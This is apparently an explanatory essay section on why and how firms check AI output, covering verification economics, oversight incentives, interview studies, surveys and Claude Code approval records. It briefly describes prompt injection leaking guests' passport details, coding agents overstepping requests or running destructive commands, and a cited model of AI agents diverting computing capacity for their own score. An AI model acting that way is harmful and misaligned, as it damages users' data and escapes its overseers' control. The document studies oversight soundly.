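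Some errors are never discovered, so a firm can underestimate what checking is worth to it. If the hotel discovers only one in five of its pricing errors, it will put the error rate at 0.4% and conclude that each check loses €0.88. It would then stop checking, even though each check was earning it €3.60. The problem is worse at the bank, where errors are seldom discovered.

The figure for E is also open to dispute. When one applicant wrongly misses an interview, another usually gets it, so part of the €5,000 is a transfer rather than a loss to society. Even if half of it is a transfer, society still gains €33.70 from a full check. The applicant's claim to fair treatment doesn't depend on this calculation.

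Finally, the model treats each firm in isolation. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert computing capacity from the work their owners want. If all firms spend more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the reduction in diversion. More verification therefore does not always make people better off, but moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can. Pinter's agents pursue a score of their own, so the result applies only loosely to software that misreads CVs.

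### Better software, less checking

As software improves, the error rate p falls and checks find fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, the hotel would lose €0.60 on every full check and should stop making them, which would harm nobody else. At the bank, society would still gain about €15.70 per full check, but the bank would now have to bear about 12% of the applicant's loss to prefer a full check to a glance. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would have to bear 62%. A liability rule that works today may therefore stop working after a software update, even though a full check is still worthwhile for society.

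Even a firm that wants careful checks has to persuade its employees to make them. Suppose the €2 cost of a check is the recruiter's own effort, and the bank pays the recruiter a fixed sum for each correct final decision. A recruiter who accepts everything is right 98% of the time, and checking raises this to 99.4%. To make the extra 1.4 percentage points worth €2 to the recruiter, the bank must pay about €143 per correct decision. If the error rate is 0.2% instead of 2%, it must pay about €1,430.

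Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under such schemes the expected payment needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under more elaborate schemes that reward only accuracy, the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer. The result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose "human-AI contracting paradox" is the subject of Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A related model by Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) implies that an organisation that needs human effort may choose to invest less in its AI's reliability.

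Yin and colleagues propose planting errors that the employer already knows how to correct, and paying the worker a bonus for each one corrected. If the bank planted errors in 5% of CVs and paid €57 for each one caught, the recruiter could expect €2 per CV however accurate the software became. The planted errors must look like real ones, or recruiters will check only those. The scheme solves the bank's problem of motivating its recruiters, but gives the bank no new reason to want careful checks.

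*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the worker's decision to check. Its "verification surplus" has the same form as p·d·F − c, except that F is the worker's own stake in the result, less the effort of redoing the task. Since that stake differs from the employer's, a worker can rationally skip checks that the employer would want. The model also predicts abrupt changes, because a small difference in a worker's ability to find errors can determine whether they check at all. At the hotel, if the only alternative is no check, a check pays at a catch rate of 26% and loses money at 24%.

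*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar jump when an AI reviewer checked drafts written by another AI. In 96% of reviews, the reviewer either looked nothing up or made all nine lookups needed to cover every line. It switched from one to the other at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. People may be more inclined to check only part of a draft.

### Penalty clauses as evidence of a working overseer

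Bauer considers contracts as a way to make careful oversight profitable. A client who buys AI-assisted expert work, such as an audit, can't see whether the provider still employs people who could step in when the AI fails. In the model, the provider can prove that it does only by promising to pay if the work fails, since a provider without such people would have to pay more often.

The promised payment must be large enough to compensate clients on average, even though they can't prove every failure. If they can prove 80% of failures, it must be at least 1.25 times the loss. If the reviewer and the producer also rely on the same underlying AI model, they tend to make the same errors, which are then harder to prove. In a mid-range case from Bauer, the payment must be about 2.1 times the loss. It must also be small enough for the provider to afford and for a court to enforce.

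Enforcement is the main difficulty. According to Bauer, American courts enforce only compensation for the loss, so no provider there can credibly certify its human backup in this way. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court judgment, English courts have allowed penalties larger than the loss, as long as they are not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would recognise human backup as such an interest only where enforceable promises already support a market for it.

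This circularity creates two stable outcomes. With Bauer's figures for England, if the parties expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, their expectations rise towards four times the loss. If they expect less, their expectations fall back to compensation for the loss alone. A deep and lasting withdrawal of insurance for AI work could push expectations below 1.77 times the loss, and restoring the insurance would not raise them again.

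Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, acknowledges that no court has yet tested the premise that human backup is a legitimate interest. The 1.77 figure comes from calibration, not measurement, and other assumptions put it anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.2. Bauer had a computer check part of the mathematics, but that does not confirm the legal premise.

Bauer's penalties go to the client, so a contract between the bank and its software supplier would pay the rejected applicant nothing, though it could still protect the applicant indirectly. Suppose the supplier employs the reviewer and owes the bank four times its €50 loss for each error. If the bank can prove every error, the supplier loses €200 per error, which is above the €158 at which a full check becomes cheaper overall than a glance. If the bank can prove only half the errors, the supplier's expected loss is €100 per error, and its reviewer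 only glances.

### How cost pressure wears checks down

A firm that starts with careful checks may not keep them. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to save effort. Daily work leaves room for small variations, so under these pressures practice drifts towards the limit of what is safe, even if nobody decides to abandon a safeguard.

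Rasmussen's examples include the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, each trying to run their own part of the business cheaply, and none of them could easily see the combined risk.

Suppose a manager at the bank cuts the three-minute review by a fifth every quarter. The review lasts 74 seconds after one year, 30 after two and 12 after three, which is close to the nine-second glance. The first cut saves €400 per 1,000 CVs. If it lowers the catch rate from 70% to 65%, one more applicant loses €5,000, but only the saving appears in the bank's accounts.

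Adding a second reviewer may not stop the drift. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors catch 91% between them. If one stops reading, the other still catches 70%, and the bank may not notice. Rasmussen argues that layered defences tend to decay under cost pressure because a lapse in one layer has no immediate, visible effect.

This account draws heavily on investigations of disasters, so it doesn't show how many firms under similar pressure kept their checks intact. But checks at the bank could decay further than those at a shipping company before anyone intervened, because wrongful rejections seldom lead to an event that exposes the failure, as a capsized ferry eventually does.

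Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help for long, because people adapt to them and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while they keep up the pressure. The most promising remedy is to show people where the limit of safe practice lies and let them learn to work near it. Planted errors could do this at the bank. If recruiters caught 70% in January and 40% in June, the decline would be clear. The bank would still need a reason to reverse it, because the applicants would suffer nearly all of the harm from missed errors.

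## What managers and developers say in interviews

Most of the managers and developers whom researchers have interviewed describe their checks on AI in terms of margins, working code and having someone accountable for the results. They talk less often about harm to people outside the organisation. This is what we would expect if firms check AI mainly where its mistakes cost them money.

### Ten executives in Spain

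Salgado-Criado asked about these aims most directly, in interviews held between March and May 2023 with ten executives based in Spain. Three directed data science teams, three ran operations, two were commercial managers, one directed research and development, and one managed human resources. They worked in airlines, hotels, banking and retail, where AI forecast demand, set fares and room prices, planned seasonal discounts, assessed risk or predicted which customers were about to leave. Each interview lasted about an hour. For comparison, Salgado-Criado also interviewed a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist.

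Some executives used "oversight" to mean making decisions themselves, while others meant monitoring a system and handling exceptions. Salgado-Criado therefore used the control-loop account described earlier to give everyone a shared vocabulary. The aims in the study came from the managers, but the idea of calling them aims of oversight came partly from the interviewer. A manager who watches room income, for example, might otherwise have called that work revenue management.

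Salgado-Criado concludes that oversight in practice also serves business and technical objectives, "primarily in many cases of low-risk applications". Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, describe oversight as a control and safety layer.

According to the study, a company usually sets its business objectives when it decides to invest in an AI system. It then attaches a measure to each objective, and the overseer monitors those measures once the system is running. This is why a hotel manager sees revenue per available room on screen. A loss that nobody considered at the investment stage, such as unfair prices for some guests, may therefore have no measure.

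### What the managers changed

A data science director at a retail chain said that its algorithm optimised margins, but that stores sometimes had to clear excess stock, and then "you need to directly change the model". For example, the software might keep a winter coat at €100 in March because each sale earns a good profit, while the store needs the rail for summer dresses. Stepping in serves a business aim, because the overseer is adjusting working software to fit the company's changed priorities.

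A bank manager described how software that classifies customers' moods missed the irony in a message to the support team. The customer had written, "You must be proud of what you just did", and the software labelled the message "joyful". The manager commented that "clearly, we were losing a customer". Although the error was technical, the manager wanted to prevent a loss to the bank.

Another of the bank's examples turned out better for people outside the bank. During the pandemic, it relaxed its lending rules and let businesses delay payments, and many small companies survived as a result. The bank may have benefited too, since a company that survives can repay its loan.

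Some interviewees thought overseers should consider more interests than the software covers. A pricing algorithm typically maximises a single financial measure, but a person can ask whether customers will find a price acceptable. Oversight for business reasons can therefore take other people's interests into account, though mostly those of customers whose goodwill the company needs.

Human intervention can also work against people outside the company. When a bank cannot explain why its model would refuse a loan, a common tactic is to ask the applicant for more documents instead of announcing a decision. Salgado-Criado points out that this harms the customer, who gets no explanation and doesn't know where the application stands.

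### The hotel photographs

A hotel marketing manager told Salgado-Criado about software that chose hotel photos for online travel agencies. It too often picked pictures of "young girls" in the swimming pools. A good share of the people who saw these pictures went on to book, but the company adjusted the software to fit its brand image. Salgado-Criado presents this as a conflict between short-term sales and long-term marketing strategy, both of which are business aims.

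But those pictures could also affect other people. The interviews were in Spanish, and the phrase that Salgado-Criado translates as "young girls" could refer to children or to young women. If they were children, using pictures of them in a pool to sell rooms raises questions of privacy and child protection. If they were adults, using their bodies to attract bookings may demean them and other women. In either case, it matters whether they had agreed to this use of the photos.

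Salgado-Criado does not explore these questions, though the manager may well have had them in mind, since "brand image" is a convenient way to raise a moral objection in a meeting about sales. Going by the manager's stated reason, though, the aim was business, and the people in the photos benefited only because their interests matched the brand's. The manager also spoke of tweaking the software "a little" and did not mention a rule, such as never using photos of children.

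### Who answers, and to whom

These managers always gave the oversight role to a person, mainly for accountability. They seem to have meant accountability within the company, which needs somebody to be responsible for how its AI performs. For example, a commercial director can ask the revenue manager why income fell in May. Internal accountability of this kind does not give guests someone to complain to if they are charged triple the normal rate.

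It is also hard to hold an overseer fairly responsible for results. Bookings may fall because the software set bad prices or because a competitor opened next door. One interviewee in fashion retail said the price can be right, but "if the dress is horrible it will not work well". Salgado-Criado therefore advises companies not to judge oversight purely by its outcomes.

Companies often evaluate their analysts on business performance. An analyst who oversees a retail chain's pricing model described the sales season as fun but very stressful, because the analyst's work directly affects the business then. Someone in that position will probably notice a fall in sales long before they notice a pattern of unfair prices.

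### How far the claim reaches

Salgado-Criado deliberately favoured low-risk systems because managers of high-risk ones tend to talk mostly about compliance, which can crowd out technical and commercial matters. Only the banking respondents reported responsibility for high-risk systems. This sampling is a sensible way to learn about technical and commercial matters, but it partly determines the result, because an overseer has little safety work to do if the system cannot directly harm anyone. The study therefore cannot show which aim comes first for high-risk systems, and the reason for excluding most of them suggests that the order could be different.

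The study also does not measure how common anything is. Its method, grounded theory, builds hypotheses from what people say, and Salgado-Criado does not report how many of the ten executives put business first. The interviews stopped when they no longer produced new themes, which suggests that ten were enough to find the main themes among these managers, but they do not show how often each theme occurs elsewhere. Even if all ten had put business first and had been a random sample, the true share among such managers could plausibly be as low as three quarters.

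The interviews took place before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so managers had less reason to think about the Act's oversight duties than they would now. Executives also know more about what they ask of overseers than about what overseers actually do, such as how they handle the 200th alert of the day.

On the other hand, people who talk to a researcher about ethics and safety usually want to appear responsible. These managers had little to gain by exaggerating their concern for margins, so their emphasis on business is more believable. Their accounts are good evidence that some firms oversee low-risk AI mainly for commercial and technical reasons. It is reasonable to guess that most firms do, especially since no law requires them to oversee these systems for safety.

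### Does more risk bring more human oversight?

*Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) describes a public repository of 20 deployed AI systems, which covers more high-risk uses. The repository is based on interviews of about 45 minutes with people who develop, deploy or maintain AI. During each interview, the researchers and the practitioner drew a diagram of how the system worked and where people were involved. The researchers then sorted the systems by whether and how a person could affect the final output.

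| Level | Systems | What a person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 4 | Nothing to change the final output | Risk report on an older person's movement |
| Conditionally autonomous | 4 | Decide the cases that the system may not decide alone | Insurance claims |
| Human-approved | 5 | Accept or reject the output, or change the input and try again | Loan recommendations |
| Human-led | 7 | Use the output, if it helps, in a larger piece of work | Reports on CT scans |

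Jorgensen and colleagues also rated the rules around each system. The loosest level was ad hoc practice, in which a developer or user decides what to check. The stricter levels were, in order, an organisation's best practice, its formal policies, industry standards and regulation.

Jorgensen and colleagues infer that the autonomous systems may be riskier than others, although they have the least human oversight. All four were under regulation, and three were in health or care. Regulation was also the most common level among the human-led systems, which include tools for reading X-rays and CT scans, and this fits reasonably well with the idea that more risk brings more human oversight.

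In less risky fields, ad hoc practices were common and there were often no stricter rules. For instance, an organisation that bought a writing assistant chose the least restrictive content filter its supplier offered. It is unclear how many systems relied only on ad hoc practices, because Jorgensen and colleagues name two in one passage but imply in another that three of the four conditionally autonomous systems did.

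One of several possible explanations for the regulated autonomous systems is that regulation is a poor measure of risk. For example, the fourth autonomous system blurs images, and data protection law could apply to such a tool even if it endangered nobody.

Another is that "autonomous" describes only the last step. In the system for older people, a physiotherapist supervises the exercises and can ask for a new recording if the first is poor. A second model then writes a risk report that nobody reviews. The mental health tool produces a preliminary report for healthcare providers, who presumably read it before they treat anyone. People exercised a good deal of control over this tool before launch, when a group of people with lived experience, a project board, and clinical and technical leads all had to approve it.

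Regulation may also replace human review. A health service may feel more comfortable letting a tool run on its own once it has shown a regulator that the tool is safe.

The pattern may also be due to chance. Most of the 20 systems faced some form of regulation. If 12 did, four systems picked at random would all be regulated about one time in ten. So Fabric gives us reason to doubt that human oversight simply rises with risk, but it does not establish a different rule.

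Fabric records what people can do to an output rather than why the organisation wants them involved, but two of the workflows suggest a motive. At a lender, credit officers accept or reject the software's recommendation, and the number of officers who must review an application depends partly on the size of the loan. Presumably larger loans get more reviewers. If so, a property company that wants €2 million may get three reviewers, while someone who needs €5,000 for a car to get to work gets one. The amount of review would then depend on the lender's potential loss rather than the harm a refusal could do to the applicant.

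In the second case, an insurer's software denies a claim without human review if the claim is simple and the software is highly confident that it should be denied. If the claim is complicated or the software is less confident, an analyst decides. Customers can appeal afterwards. The software therefore acts alone on an outcome that saves the insurer money and hurts the customer. An insurer that worried most about wrongful denials would instead automate the easy approvals and send every denial to an analyst.

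Jorgensen and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and could not verify what practitioners told them. They note that most organisations want to appear compliant, so some may have described stricter rules than they follow. The early interviews also asked less about rules, and the later follow-ups varied in detail.

### What developers say

People who build AI systems tend to give technical reasons for involving humans. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) draws on two engineers' diaries about a software company's customer-support chatbot and on interviews with eight AI experts. The company wanted to respond to customers faster and give them more accurate troubleshooting advice. The first version of the chatbot took its answers from manuals, but these often differed from what support staff did,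 so the engineers rebuilt it around material written by people. They also gave support staff a web page for updating topics and seeing which questions the chatbot had failed to resolve.

The staff's corrections were meant to make the advice accurate, a technical aim that served the company's interest in faster support. Customers also benefited, because they wanted their problems fixed. Business priorities shaped the choice of model, the chatbot's scope and the timing of its launch. People sometimes disagreed with the automated scores, but human evaluation took so long that the team used it selectively.

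This is better evidence of how oversight works than of why it exists. Suksakul and colleagues asked what characterises the "necessary" human oversight of AI development, so they assumed from the start that it was needed. Much of the diary is also about building the chatbot rather than monitoring it in use. Risk and safety are among the themes, but there is no example of a harm to a customer that somebody was trying to prevent.

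*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Fourteen of the agents were in full use and six were in pilots. The teams limited what agents could do alone and had experts check their work, again mainly because they could not otherwise rely on the results. Some released agents to their own employees first, since mistakes there had less serious consequences and experts were close at hand.

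One of these agents helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. Its builders learn about its mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. A check that protects revenue may therefore protect patients too, but a team that tracks only financial losses will miss delays that cost nobody money.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described how they oversee agents that write code. The researchers asked them what oversight meant instead of giving them a definition, which avoids the vocabulary problem in Salgado-Criado's study. The developers mostly wanted correct code that did what they had intended. Accountability to colleagues was again a reason for oversight. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues who decide how to combine parts of the software rely on the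 developer knowing exactly how the code works.

The same study shows how oversight varies with the stakes when no law is involved. Developers checked thoroughly when an agent changed a large existing program, where a mistake could break other people's work. They checked prototypes less thoroughly, and one was happy to let the agent "just run wild". Developers mentioned outsiders mainly when they worried about where customers' data went after an agent sent it to another company. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as Dhanorkar and colleagues do. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and coding agents now produce far more code than anyone could read line by line.

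Some practitioners see close human involvement as temporary. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), another interview study, nearly everyone agreed that having a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to looser supervision. A participant from the energy industry wanted to build confidence in a system and then "incrementally release the human". Salgado-Criado's managers reported much the same change, from checking many individual cases to watching overall figures.

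This plan makes sense if the aim is technical, because a good track record is a reason to check less. It makes less sense if the aim is accountability, since somebody must still answer for a system even if it is right 99.9% of the time. One participant, who worked on defence surveillance, could not adopt the plan because national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, however well the software performs. The law is clearly the reason for the human's role in this case, which is an exception among these interviews.

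Universities also use overseers for quality assurance. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for 159 statistics students. The researchers used workshops, questionnaires and weekly meetings rather than interviews. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week, and the students were told that this was for quality assurance. The lecturer wanted to know how good the feedback was before letting it affect what students saw, so the team used it to update the model only once. Even after the researchers improved the tutors' screens, the tutors were never sure that their work made a difference. Interviews about aims can easily miss this problem, because a manager can sincerely say that oversight exists to help students even when the overseers have almost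 no influence on the system.

### One oversight function or two?

Companies already oversee AI for their own reasons, so Salgado-Criado suggests that they add legal and ethical limits to the measures their overseers already watch, instead of creating a separate safety function that might conflict with the business one. At the hotel chain, the revenue manager's screen could show the average difference between the prices offered to guests of different nationalities, with a red line at 2%.

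Adding the new figure to the manager's screen would be cheaper than paying a separate reviewer to look for unfair prices. A reviewer who worked one eight-hour day a week, 48 weeks a year, at €40 an hour would cost €15,360 a year. An analyst might add the figure in a week, for €1,600, and the manager could check it in a minute each morning. Since no law requires the chain to do either, it is much more likely to accept the cheaper option. Without an option like this, many low-risk systems would probably have no safety check.

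The revenue manager also knows the system better than an outside reviewer would. If guests from one country suddenly pay more, the manager may know they have all come for the same trade fair. Managers can catch problems that no metric covers. Hardly anyone would have thought to set a limit on photos of girls in swimming pools, but a marketing manager who knew the hotels noticed them.

The best argument against the proposal comes from Salgado-Criado's interviews. If companies judge analysts on business results, an analyst who enforces a costly ethical limit will look worse at the job. Salgado-Criado recognises that organisational pressure can bias oversight and says companies must guarantee the overseer's independence, but that is hard to do when the overseer's promotion depends on revenue.

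According to Salgado-Criado, overseers also need the power to change a model's priorities, as the retail director did to clear stock. They could use the same power to weaken a safety limit. For example, a revenue manager who can tell the software to stop protecting margins may also be able to move the red line from 2% to 5% in a bad quarter. The AI Act does not set such values, and Salgado-Criado expects deployers to have considerable flexibility to choose them.

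The recruiter at the bank has a screen that shows how often the software shortlists women compared with men. The bank has set a lower limit of 0.8, and today the ratio is 0.78. To correct this, the recruiter has to read another 100 CVs, which will delay the appointment by a week, and the bank judges the recruiter on how fast they fill posts. If the recruiter can change the limit, they may start to think 0.75 is reasonable, but if only a compliance officer can change it, the recruiter has to explain why the bank should accept a lower one.

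Speed and fairness conflict however the bank divides the work. Salgado-Criado counts possible conflict between two functions as a drawback, but having two functions means other people can hear the argument. If a single function handles both, the recruiter settles the conflict alone, perhaps without noticing it.

Other practitioners and researchers also see a need for some independence. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study of people in industry, eight participants wanted human checks at certain points, three said that human decisions need accountability, and two called for companies to have mandatory oversight roles. Though few, these last two show that some people inside companies doubt that existing roles are enough. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational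 protection to exercise independent judgement. A revenue manager with a sales target could have all of these except organisational protection.

A limit on unfairness is only useful if somebody has to ask for it, and an older study shows what can happen when that is nobody's job. *Human-Centered AI Design in Reality* (Hartikainen, Väänänen and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with practitioners from 12 companies in Finland that develop AI, mostly for business clients. The developers compared a system's results with the client's expectations and measures. Many used training data from outside sources, but none reported testing it for bias. These companies were building systems, not overseeing them in use, and practice may have changed since.

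A middle way is to let the same person watch all the measures but give someone else control over the ethical limits. The revenue manager would monitor the price differences between guests, but only a compliance officer could change the limit on them. This keeps most of the savings and the manager's knowledge of the system. The bank's recruitment software can do much more harm, so the compliance officer should also be able to suspend it, as in the division of work described earlier. Oversight of the mental health tool in Fabric went further, since several separate groups had to approve the tool before launch.

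None of these studies compares companies that have one oversight function with companies that have two, so they don't show how much a separate function costs or how many more problems it finds. Salgado-Criado's evidence comes mostly from low-risk systems, where merging the two is easiest to defend. A company that merges them should at least change how it judges the overseer. For example, the revenue manager could lose the quarter's bonus whenever the price difference stayed above 2% without good reason, so that the manager would also lose money when guests were charged unfairly.

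## What surveys and usage records show about checking in practice

Interviews can show why some managers want people to check AI, but not how many organisations do this or how much they check. Surveys and usage records provide some of these numbers, but much less information about whom the checks are meant to protect, mainly because few researchers have asked.

### How much output companies review

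McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024 for the March 2025 edition of *The state of AI*, which gives the most direct figures on checking. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed everything it produced before use, for example before a customer saw a chatbot's reply. A similar share said employees checked at most 20% of the output.

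People in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to report full review. McKinsey doesn't explain why, but these firms sell advice under their own names and clients can sue them if it is wrong, so they have a strong commercial reason to check. Checking also benefits their clients.

The question covered how much AI output people check, not how carefully they check it. A hotel chain whose staff glance at every AI-written reply to a complaint would count as reviewing everything, while one whose staff closely study a fifth of the replies would count among those that check the least.

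*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's latest survey, which 1,719 people in 97 countries answered between 4 May and 8 June 2026. McKinsey asked whether organisations had determined "how and when model outputs need a human in the loop", and gave the example of "human validation to ensure accuracy", which is a technical aim. Taken literally, the question would allow a company to answer yes after deciding that none of its outputs need a human. *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, from PPC Land, reports that the previous edition of the survey described the practice in much the same way.

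Human review was more common among "high performers", the 6% of respondents who credited AI with significant value and at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit. Tinkoff and colleagues recommend it for a business reason, as they count it among the practices that help companies profit from AI. But there were only 92 high performers, and the comparison cannot show whether review raises profits or profitable companies can better afford reviewers. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in finding that good management raises profits.

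Of the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own jobs and gave their rank, 72% were executives or senior managers. They know their company's policy but may not know whether employees follow it. These senior respondents were also less likely to report at least one negative effect of using AI at work, such as stress or feeling overwhelmed by the volume of its output (31%, compared with 47% of middle managers and more junior employees).

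Some organisations are looking for evidence that would let them review less. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that experts first judge the AI's answers on pilot tasks, using the same standards they apply to their own work. The organisation then uses their judgements to calibrate a rule for releasing later answers without review. At the bank, such a rule would protect applicants only if the bank's idea of a good shortlist already included treating them fairly.

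### Risks to the company and harm to others

McKinsey also asked which AI risks organisations were working to reduce. Some of the options, such as copyright claims and damage to reputation, mainly threaten the organisation itself. Others, such as unfairness, loss of privacy, physical danger and job losses, mainly threaten its workers or people outside it. Inaccuracy, another option, could hurt anyone.

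The answers do not show whether companies used human oversight to address these risks. A company that said it was working on fairness might have appointed reviewers, or it might have only tested the software before launch.

In the 2025 edition, respondents were more likely than in early 2024 to say that they were managing inaccuracy, cybersecurity and copyright risks. These were three of the risks that most often had negative consequences "for their organizations". Because this measure covers only consequences for the organization, a bank that wrongly rejected 500 applicants could truthfully report none if it never heard from them again.

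EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two thirds used generative AI, although most were still testing it. Announcing the results, EIOPA (2026) said that 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. Its chair, Petra Hielkema, described the expansion of generative AI use as gradual and "with strong human oversight".

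RPC's *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, a law firm's summary, adds that 64% of the uses were internal and that keeping a human in the loop remained a core principle. If AI summarizes an internal meeting poorly, most of the harm falls on the insurer. Much of this oversight may therefore protect the insurer first, though a poor summary of a claim could also lower a customer's payout. Policies and principles also show only what insurers intend to do, and these insurers were describing theirs to a supervisor.

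Official figures for Britain are older and include less about checking. The Bank of England reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) that 75% of financial firms used AI. About 55% of the uses involved automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024), but that figure doesn't cover what people do about those decisions. An updated survey is under way, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

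### Why individuals check

In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 American adults (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). They asked an open question about whether, why and how people checked the results they got from generative AI. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who always did, and 24% said they rarely or never checked.

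Several of their reasons resemble the aims of organisations. One person always checked because "I am responsible for the results". Another feared that a mistake would make them look stupid in front of readers, a third did not want to send a client something wrong, and a fourth checked because the company's AI policy required it. Most of these people were protecting themselves or their employer, though the client would also benefit.

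Kelley and colleagues do not report how common these reasons were. Only 46% of the full sample used generative AI for work at all, so many of the answers concern tasks outside work, such as looking something up. People may also overstate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible.

Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Such checks can catch an invented quotation, but not the parsing error that put an applicant in 140th place, because the CVs at the top of the list look fine. Some people never checked because they used AI to save time and checking was an extra step. Employers face the same trade-off when they decide how long a recruiter may spend on each CV.

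### What an approval prompt protects

The most detailed records of people overseeing AI come from programming, where coding agents read and edit files, run commands and test the results. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent originally asked for approval by default before changing any file or running any command.

Suppose a programmer at the hotel chain asks an agent to repair the calendar on the booking page. The agent may ask to edit a file, install a software package and delete a folder of old test data. The programmer can refuse each request before anything happens, which makes the programmer a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. A refusal saves the chain's files if the agent has picked the wrong folder, or saves the programmer an afternoon and the chain a computing fee if the agent is about to rewrite the whole booking page.

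The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes two dangers. One is accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files or clearing a database that a live service depends on. The other is prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. Either could hurt people outside the company. If the agent wipes the hotel's bookings, guests may arrive to find no room, and if it follows hidden instructions, it may send their passport details to a thief.

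But developers usually step in because of more ordinary problems. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, asking why they intervened and letting them choose several reasons.

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
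| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The three most common reasons are technical. The last two concern damage, which could be to the developer's own files or to a customer's records. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to pause when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

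*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes an example of an ordinary interruption. A user asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Developers worry about how agents could affect other people. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 68% were very or extremely concerned that agents might leak personal data, and 65% wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. More concerned developers were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their requests, but not more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

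### Approving, interrupting and letting the agent run

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, whereas usage records show what they did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on Claude Code records from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

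Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. That is plausible, but as the company acknowledges, they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

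Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, the user had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). These categories cover about two thirds of the interruptions, and none concerns harm to anyone other than the user.

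However, Claude had to infer these motives from the session. If a programmer types "stop, use the other table", the correction might protect customers' records or merely fix a bug. Both would probably count as technical, so the largest category could include corrections made out of concern for customers.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its business customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of these actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, which are harder to approve step by step. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But customers may also review the results later, and Anthropic cannot see those reviews.

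Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This low figure is reassuring about lost files, but less reassuring about harm to people, because an action that could be reversed may never be. For example, an agent's decision to move a job applicant to the bottom of a list is reversible in principle, even if no recruiter ever looks at that part of the list.

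### Approval without review

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. The company suspects that many users approve the prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone does not show that users approve requests without checking them. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a careful user would approve 97% of them. There is also more to disagree with in a plan than in a request to run a routine test. Stronger evidence comes from users who avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

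In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other outside services. The overall figure was 61% among developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code and 67% among those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading code and reviewing actions seem to be separate habits, even though reading the code may not reveal that a harmful command was run.

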